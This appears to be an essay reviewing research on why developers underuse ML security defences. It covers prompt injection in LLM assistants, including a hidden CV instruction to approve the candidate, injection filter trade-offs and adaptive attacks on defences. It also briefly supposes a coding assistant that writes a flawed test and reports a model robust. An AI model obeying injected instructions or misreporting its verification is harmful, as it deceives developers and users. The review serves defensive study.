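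Suppose the lender adds an assistant that reads applicants' letters, looks up their accounts and drafts replies. An input filter would check each letter before the model receives it, and an output filter would check each reply before anyone sends it. A limit on actions might let the model open only the account of the applicant who wrote the letter. The developer could separate the letter from the model's instructions by marking where the letter begins and ends, or by giving it to a second model that has no access to accounts and returns only the loan amount and term.

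### Prompt injection

The main threat to such an assistant is prompt injection. A letter could contain instructions that the model follows. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment program that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the program to approve it. The model receives the developer's instructions and the CV as one text and predicts what comes next, with no reliable way to separate instructions from the material it is processing.

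Web developers face a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form. Parameterised queries can solve it by making the database treat whatever the user typed as data. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent. Marking the untrusted text makes attacks harder, but blocking known phrases achieves little because an attacker can always rephrase. He recommends using ordinary code to restrict the model's actions, and repeats the rule that a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes that person's text. The lender's assistant could then show an applicant their own account but couldn't approve the loan.

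An experiment in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) supports this advice. The researchers hid secrets in a model's instructions and built an attacker that changed its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When separate code checked the replies against fixed rules, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. But secrets are easy to filter because the developer knows exactly what must not appear, which isn't the case for a reply that promises an applicant the wrong interest rate. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, whose verification tool the paper recommends.

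Ready-made limits on actions are harder to find. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions, with Android apps. Android developers choose from a list of permissions that the operating system supplies, but agents have no comparable list. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), giving different models different privileges makes a system less flexible, and fixed rules require somebody to write a very precise policy. The systems that *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) examined logged agents' actions, but operators seldom blocked any beforehand, since they didn't want to hinder performance.

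It is unclear how often prompt injection attacks succeed. OWASP (2026) again ranked prompt injection first in the list of risks it published in August, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have fallen outside the top ten if the ranking had been based only on recorded incidents. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent it. Companies may also fail to notice attacks or keep quiet about them, and the low count is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

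### What 28 independent developers protected

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, interviewed 28 people in China who build and distribute AI agents on their own initiative, outside a company. They recruited 20 participants through the social network Rednote and six through WeChat. Only one participant had a background in security or privacy. Thirteen had written their own software around a model, and eight used platforms that require little or no programming. The interviews lasted 40 minutes on average.

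These developers mainly tried to protect their users' personal data. Twenty-one took precautions when designing their agents, such as collecting little data or choosing a well-known provider. Nine wrote their own code to find and remove sensitive details. Many built safeguards by hand because they didn't know specialised tools existed, as in the interviews by Mink and colleagues. Thirteen still sent user data to outside services or stored it unencrypted.

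They also worried about false or harmful output, which they tended to regard as a security problem. Only one raised prompt injection without being asked. Eight recognised that someone could attack an agent with crafted text, and one of them had seen a viewer's comment make a digital presenter meow. Eleven didn't know about risks such as evasion or the reverse engineering of models, even when the interviewers named them. Not knowing about some of these risks does little harm, because a developer who rents a model has less reason to worry that someone will copy it.

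Their practice was better than their awareness in one respect. Ten of them restricted their agents to fixed workflows because they didn't trust the model to behave reliably. This is also a good defence against prompt injection, because an attacker can't make the model add steps to a fixed workflow.

Nine developers said a lack of time, money or computing power was an obstacle, and nine said they had put security off until later. They wanted a working product first and thought protection unnecessary while they had few users. Thirteen found the platforms opaque, and 11 said their products received little or no outside auditing. Ten placed at least part of the responsibility on others, mostly the platforms and model providers. Data scientists in companies often left protection to another department, an option these developers didn't have. A provider can secure its own servers, but it can't know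 which of an application's actions should be off limits to strangers.

Boenisch and colleagues and Mink and colleagues both found that machine-learning practitioners had low awareness of threats. Zhang and colleagues report this correctly in their literature review, yet they also contrast their own participants with earlier practitioners whom they describe as broadly aware of threats. The independent developers they studied look much like those earlier practitioners. The findings rest on what volunteers said about their own work, since nobody inspected or attacked the agents.

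Other recent research covers related topics. Klymenko and colleagues conducted interviews about privacy, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) studies how software practitioners decide whether to grant an agent's permission requests. The latter cites a review that found users face either approval fatigue or uncontrolled agents. There seems to be no published experiment in which developers had to secure a language-model application and researchers then attacked it.

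### Choosing a filter setting

Developers still have decisions to make when they use a ready-made filter. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google's Vertex AI lets them set one of five thresholds for each of four kinds of content: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. That makes 5⁴ = 625 combinations. A developer who thinks of harmful output as the security problem, as many of the 28 did, could set all four to the strictest level and still not filter for injected instructions.

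In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, Maiorano (2026) measured how much a setting can matter. The application was a programming tutor that should give hints but not finished solutions, so the likely attackers were its own students. Maiorano tested two existing filters, NeMo Guardrails and Prompt Guard, and one of his own on 369 attacks and 111 legitimate questions.

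| Filter and setting | Attacks let through | Legitimate questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails, strict | 0 (0%) | 18 (16.22%) |
| NeMo Guardrails, balanced | 0 (0%) | 18 (16.22%) |
| NeMo Guardrails, permissive | 9 (2.44%) | 0 (0%) |
| Prompt Guard, calibrated threshold (0.031) | 142 (38.5%) | 4 (3.6%) |
| Prompt Guard, threshold 0.05 | 150 (40.7%) | 0 (0%) |
| Maiorano's filter | 171 (46.3%) | 0 (0%) |

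The names of the settings are a poor guide to their effects. "Strict" and "balanced" gave identical results, while "permissive" still stopped nearly all the attacks. A developer who chose "balanced" because it sounded moderate would have turned away about one student in six.

The better setting depends on the traffic. Attacks made up 77% of the test set, but suppose a real tutor receives 1,000 questions a day and 10 of them are attacks. The strict setting would refuse about 160 legitimate questions a day. The permissive setting would let through an attack about every four days. It might also refuse some legitimate questions, because zero refusals out of 111 in the test is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7%. The permissive setting is clearly better for a tutor, but letting through one attack every four days could be a disaster for an assistant that can transfer money.

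Calibrating a filter on one's own data helps only if there is enough data. Maiorano chose the Prompt Guard threshold on a separate set of examples, aiming to refuse no more than 1% of legitimate questions, but the filter refused 3.6% in the test. That set can have contained only about 28 legitimate questions. If a filter wrongly refuses 3.6% of legitimate questions, the chance that it refuses none of 28 is 0.964²⁸, or about 36%, so a developer could easily conclude that it never refuses them.

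The experiment tested software, not developers, so it doesn't show which setting people would choose. All the questions were synthetic, and the attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a determined student would adapt. None of the 171 attacks that passed Maiorano's filter obtained a solution, because the model provider's own filter rejected 71 and the tutor refused the other 100. He prefers his filter partly because it takes 2.5 milliseconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds for NeMo Guardrails. Students who already have to wait for a language model's answer might accept the longer delay if it meant that 9 attacks passed the filter instead of 171.

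Training a model to resist injected instructions can, like filtering, make it refuse harmless requests. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models that their makers had trained this way in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. When a harmless task came late in the prompt, refusals rose from below 10% to as much as 90%. A developer who moves a customer's letter from the top of the prompt to the bottom could therefore break the application without changing any security setting.

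*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a program can search 48 combinations of guardrail settings for good ones. That would spare developers some guesswork, but they would still have to supply realistic attacks and legitimate requests, and decide how many refusals they can accept.

### An experiment with Gemini

Developers increasingly have coding assistants write such code. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, tested whether an assistant makes the result more secure. They hired freelancers on Upwork for $60 each. After excluding 30 who hadn't used the tools assigned to them, they analysed 159, with 53 in each of three groups. One group used the free version of Google's Gemini, one used the paid version, and one had to work without AI.

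Participants had to write Python code that let a website's users register, log in, and add and delete their links. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security. Two reviewers then scored the 138 working solutions out of five, giving one point for secure password storage and one for avoiding each of four other weaknesses.

| Share of working solutions with the weakness | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
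|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40.4% | 17.1% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting (the page runs code that a user typed in) | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery (another site sends requests in the user's name) | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |

The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. These differences weren't statistically significant, but the comparison between paid Gemini and no AI came close (p = 0.065), so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect from the assistant. The averages exclude failed solutions, which favours the free version because its users produced only 41 working solutions, compared with 47 without AI and 50 with the paid version. If every failed solution counts as zero, the averages become 1.61 without AI, 1.60 with the free version and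 2.13 with the paid one.

Participants with more programming experience scored higher. About five more years of experience raised the odds of earning each point by 43% according to the paper's text, but by 23% according to its table. The correlation was weak (0.2), and experienced developers may differ from others in other ways. Security experience made no significant difference, and participants who had it scored slightly lower on average.

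Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini can't fully replace programming experience, but their analysis can't really settle this because it doesn't test whether experience matters less to people who have an assistant. Its estimated benefit of paid Gemini is at least as large as that of five extra years of experience, although much less certain. The average solution in every group had about three of the five weaknesses, so neither Gemini nor experience was enough to prevent them.

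Participants didn't seem to realise this. They rated the security of their own solutions at 5.2 to 5.5 out of 7 on average. They gave Gemini a usability score of about 76, well above any of the cryptography libraries in the study by Acar and colleagues. Again, a tool that participants found easy to use produced a good deal of insecure code.

### What carries over to machine-learning defences

The task involved a website with user accounts, so its failure rates don't measure how well developers apply adversarial training, differential privacy or filters for language models. The differences between weaknesses are more useful, and the assistant seems to have helped most with password storage, which has a well-known solution that suits nearly every website. Even so, one participant reported that Gemini's first answers stored passwords as plain text. Protection against cross-site request forgery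 hardly changed, and only four participants mentioned addressing it.

Installing an old robustness library, wrapping a model and calling the trainer are also tasks with standard solutions, so a coding assistant should help more people complete them. Applying the defence correctly also depends on facts about the project. An assistant that reads all the code could find the line that scales the images and choose a perturbation bound to match, perhaps more reliably than a practitioner would. But it can't learn from the code how often one customer may visit a restaurant, or which actions a bank's applicants should be able to trigger, so it will guess unless it asks.

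Coding assistants could also make a wrong guess look more convincing. An assistant that sets the perturbation bound in the wrong units may well write a test with the same bound, run it, and report that the model is robust, giving the developer no sign that the defence has failed.

Similar problems already occur in ordinary software. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes an audit of 200 applications built mostly by telling an assistant what was wanted. More than 90% had at least one vulnerability, and some contained security functions that were only placeholders. A developer who checks only that the program runs would not notice if a function named as a filter let everything through.

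Findings about coding assistants go out of date quickly. Egli and Balebako note that earlier experiments disagree about whether assistants make code less secure, and blame inconsistent methods, but the models have also changed a great deal. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, compared repairs by language models with developers' repairs of the same faults. Llama 3.3, an older model, introduced 135 vulnerabilities and developers 12. On a smaller set of faults, the newer GPT-5.4 nano introduced 3 and developers 2. The sets differ, so these figures don't measure the improvement exactly, but the newer model came close to matching developers. But *SecureForge* (2026) found that leading models still wrote some insecure code when users explicitly asked for secure code.

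No published study seems to have tested whether an assistant can apply a machine-learning defence correctly. Such a study would be much easier to run than one of practitioners, because researchers could give an assistant the image classifier and the library 200 times overnight and attack every model it produced, without recruiting anyone. But repeating one carefully worded request would reveal little about ordinary use. Researchers would first need to collect requests from real practitioners, who may forget to mention the pixel range or ask only for "a more secure model".

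## Objections to blaming the tools

The studies of practitioners suggest that effective defences exist and practitioners have good reason to use them, but confusing libraries and poor documentation stop them from doing so. This would explain why so few models are well protected. If so, better tools would lead to better-protected models. But researchers have raised serious objections to each part of this explanation.

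### Specialists also misjudge defences

Many defences looked effective in the paper that introduced them but failed soon afterwards. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, explain why even specialists find defences hard to judge. Robustness depends on the worst input an attacker could find, and failing to find an input that defeats a defence doesn't prove that none exists. In their example, a system fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who looks for it deliberately may find it.

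Researchers therefore need adaptive attacks, which are designed to break a specific defence using knowledge of how it works. Existing attacks with default settings are not enough, because they were tuned against older defences. Gradient masking, where the defence makes the model's gradients useless, often misleads researchers. Attacks that follow the gradients then fail, even though inputs that fool the model still exist.

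Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences and got round all of them. Most of the defences added no robustness. One kept only the largest values in each layer of a network and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input could change which values were kept, so the gradient at one point was a poor guide to the model's behaviour nearby. Nearly all the original papers had reported adaptive attacks, so their authors had tried to follow good practice, but the attacks that succeeded were simpler than the ones they had used. Tramèr and colleagues selected the defences to illustrate different ideas, so 13 out of 13 isn't a failure rate for defences in general. But they reported every defence they selected, so they didn't get that result by leaving out defences they had failed to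 break.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers had shown more than thirty published defences to be ineffective by 2025. Diffusion purification, a newer method, uses an image-generating model to clean each input before classification. Its inventors reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a later estimate of 45.83%.

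*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested ways of cleaning images that need less computation, using shopping pages shown to an AI agent. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% under an attack that wasn't adapted to the compression and 8.3% under one that was. With added noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. Better documentation of the settings would not have helped, because a practitioner could take a defence like this from a library, set it up exactly as documented, test it with a standard attack and get a reassuring result.

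Adversarial training has done better. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as still robust in tests, but hard to scale to large models and unable to generalise to kinds of attack it wasn't designed for. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks in which worst-case accuracy was lower than random guessing would achieve. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call even robustness to small, bounded changes "largely unsolved". That is a little pessimistic, given how much the best CIFAR-10 results have improved. But even against the best model that Bunzel lists, attacks succeed on about one image in four, which can do a lot of damage.

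An effective defence exists for image classifiers when there is a clear bound on how much an attacker can perturb the image. Experts know roughly what accuracy under attack to expect, so if a practitioner's model falls far below it, it makes sense to ask whether the library was to blame. For many other defences, nobody knows what results someone who applies them correctly should get.

### Defences that conflict with each other

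The data scientist at the lender may want protection against both evasion and membership inference, so she would have to combine defences. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built a system that tries combinations automatically. They used a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and counted two defences as conflicting if combining them worsened accuracy or a measure of protection beyond a 2% threshold.

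Eight of the 15 pairs of defences conflicted. All five pairs that included adversarial training conflicted, including one that combined it with differential privacy applied at deployment. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that adversarial training changes a model's decision boundaries in a way that makes membership inference easier. If that holds for credit models, the data scientist could apply adversarial training perfectly as a defence against evasion and still reduce borrowers' privacy.

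The timing of a defence also mattered. Removing suspicious records before adversarial training improved protection against both poisoning and evasion, but repairing the model after training conflicted with adversarial training. For three of the 15 pairs, Sharma and colleagues found a conflict where earlier researchers had reported none, possibly because the earlier researchers had used different versions of the defences. A practitioner who read the literature carefully could therefore still have chosen a bad combination.

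Sharma and colleagues also report that defences applied before or during training interfered with others in more than 95% of combinations. They count improvements as interference too, so the figure overstates how often defences conflict. All their results come from one small network and one dataset, so we can't tell from them which combinations would conflict in a credit model.

Their trouble running the code does support blaming the tools. Of the 35 published defences they started with, 11 had no public code. They set aside four designed for tabular data, and six of the remaining 20 had faults they couldn't repair. When Carlini and colleagues assembled *AutoAdvExBench*, they found 211 suitable papers with code but got only 46 to work, usually giving up after a few hours on each. Most failures came from outdated libraries or missing instructions. This was research code, which is usually less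 polished than a maintained library, but even specialists couldn't run much of it.

### What real attackers do

Practitioners also need a reason to defend their models. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers mostly use simple tricks and that companies therefore prioritise other threats. In August 2022, they searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

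They also studied a commercial detector that uses images to recognise phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that looked like attempts to fool it. The methods took little effort. Attackers had blurred a logo in 23 cases, used cropping in 20 and left out the company name in 16. The researchers saw little resemblance to attacks that use gradients, but acknowledge that they can't rule them out.

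This sample is seriously limited because it contains only pages that made the detector uncertain. A well-designed evasion attack would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the researchers would never have seen that page. Attacks are also hard to recognise afterwards. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that defenders may be unable to tell an attack from data that is merely new.

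The phishing pages are evidence that attackers do try to fool models, but much weaker evidence that practitioners need the defences in robustness libraries. Adversarial training against changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel gives no assurance against an attacker who crops a logo. A security engineer who understood this and ignored the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) might be making a good decision, yet survey researchers would count the engineer's model as undefended.

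Other parts of a system can also stop attackers before they reach the model. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past checks for automated activity, fake accounts and unusual behaviour before a model examines the content of a post. The check for automated activity blocks the rapid, repeated queries that many evasion attacks depend on. Blocked attackers usually can't tell which check caught them, so they don't know what to change.

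The incident count from 2022 is now old. OWASP's 2026 ranking is newer, but it covers language-model applications, so it doesn't show how often attackers now evade credit models or image classifiers.

### Managing the risk outside the model

A company can know about a real threat and still decide that a robust model costs too much. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) compare the cost of attacks with the cost of lower accuracy. Their equation uses the share of inputs that are attacks, the cost of a successful attack, the cost of an ordinary error, and the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, and their equation treats a robust model as equally accurate on attacked and ordinary inputs.

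That is too generous to robust models. If R is the robust model's measured accuracy under attack, the model is worth having when

p × cₐ × R > (1 − p) × cₙ × z

The left side is the average saving per input from attacks that fail. The right side is the average cost of extra errors on ordinary inputs. The formula leaves out the cost of training.

For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Bunzel reports an average R of 46.7% and an average loss of 8.5 percentage points compared with ordinary models of the same design. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a successful attack has to do about 180 times as much harm as an ordinary error before the average robust model is worthwhile, and many businesses would sensibly choose not to use one.

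A lender may lose more from a fraudulent loan than from one made by mistake. Someone who receives a loan by mistake may repay it, and a court can order repayment, but a fraudster may have moved the money out of reach. Raff and colleagues accept that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude. Two of the designs that Simonetto and colleagues tested on credit data also became more accurate after adversarial training. For those designs z is negative, so the robust model is better even if nobody attacks it, as long as the training is affordable. Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. That seems high compared with the ninefold increase per step that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for a ten-step attack, although the best image models also need much more data.

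For most companies, Raff and colleagues recommend controls outside the model. A company can require users to register before they query the model, add hand-written rules, or retrain often enough that an attack stops working before the attacker benefits. It can also have people check a random sample of decisions to estimate how often attacks occur. If they find none in 3,000 applications, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000, provided they can recognise an attack.

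Two of the eight case studies by Raff and colleagues show where controls other than a robust model work and where they don't. In China, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax system's face check and obtained $77 million. Requiring people to register in person would have been a better remedy than a more robust face-recognition model. In the other case, researchers took apart an antivirus product, found text that it treated as a sign of a safe file, and added this text to malicious files. Anyone could buy the product and study it, so a robust model was one of the few practical defences. Raff and colleagues also consider robustness a priority for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others.

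Their alternatives can also be hard to use. They call differential privacy "easy to add in an API", but the Diffprivlib users in the Vermont study had great difficulty adding it correctly. A company that replaces adversarial training with other controls may still depend on someone using a difficult library correctly.

### People who never try and people who try and fail

Lack of demand, time or clear responsibility can stop developers from ever trying a defence library. Most of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed were in this position, so better error messages would not have helped them.

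These obstacles can't explain why Tumult Analytics users did so much better than Diffprivlib users in the Vermont study, because all participants had an hour to do the same tasks. Library design is the most likely reason, both for this gap and for the large differences that Acar and colleagues found between cryptography libraries.

Bad tools are therefore a good explanation for why some attempts to apply defences fail, but a much weaker one for why developers don't try. The evidence on failed attempts comes from privacy and cryptography, and nobody has made the same comparison between robustness libraries.

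### Telling the explanations apart

Several explanations can be true at once, even within one company. But they predict different results, and researchers could test most of them with fairly simple studies.

| Explanation | Result that would favour it over bad tool design | Design change that would help anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The defence is weak | Experts apply it correctly, and adaptive attacks still break their models | Built-in attack tests, and warnings on defences that researchers have broken |
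| Defences conflict | Experts' models pass with each defence alone but fail with both | Repeating every test when the user adds a defence |
| The risk is low or other controls cover it | Companies that attackers rarely target turn down a free, working robust model | A calculator for costs and attack rates |
| The accuracy loss is too great | Practitioners accept a ready-made robust model that loses one point but refuse one that loses eight | A report of accuracy before and after |
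| Nobody has the time or the responsibility | Practitioners succeed with the existing library once they have paid time and a clear assignment | Safe defaults that need little attention |

The comparison with experts needs some care because the tool can make experts fail too, as it did with most of the code collected for *AutoAdvExBench*. Researchers should therefore check that the experts' code does what the defence requires before attacking the model.

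Safe defaults work best when one answer suits nearly everyone. Keyczar's designers could choose an encryption algorithm for all its users, but no library's designers can know how large a change a particular model should withstand. They could still remove the confusion over units by having users enter the perturbation bound as a percentage of the data's range. A bound of about 3% would then mean the same thing whether pixels are scaled from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. This would help practitioners even if their main problem was lack of time.

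A library can also refuse to run until the user supplies a required parameter. An adversarial trainer could require the range of the data and stop if the bound was smaller than one brightness level or larger than the whole range. This protects people who would otherwise skip the parameter, but it can also keep them from finishing, as OpenDP's strict design probably did in the Vermont study. The error message therefore has to identify the missing number and explain how to find it. If a company faces little risk, the refusal only gives it another reason not to use the defence.

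Built-in attack tests would help with the widest range of problems. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, already runs a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, which also flags some results that may overstate robustness. RobustBench also offers more than 80 robust models that users can load with a line of code. Researchers could use these to test whether people want a defence when they don't have to build it themselves.

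A standard test can miss weak defences. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that assembles an attack to suit each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, it found significantly stronger attacks than AutoAttack, producing between 3.0% and 50.8% more inputs that fooled the model. A year earlier, Tramèr and colleagues had written that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, a claim that now looks too strong. In early 2025, the best AI agent that Carlini and colleagues tested broke 21% of 51 real defence implementations. AI models have improved a lot since then, so a library may soon be able to include an agent that designs attacks for the user's own defence.

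Simple checks could catch the mistakes practitioners are likely to make with adversarial training. For example, a library could automatically run a standard attack after training and report the largest change it made, measured in brightness levels. A user who had entered the bound in the wrong units would then have a good chance of noticing.
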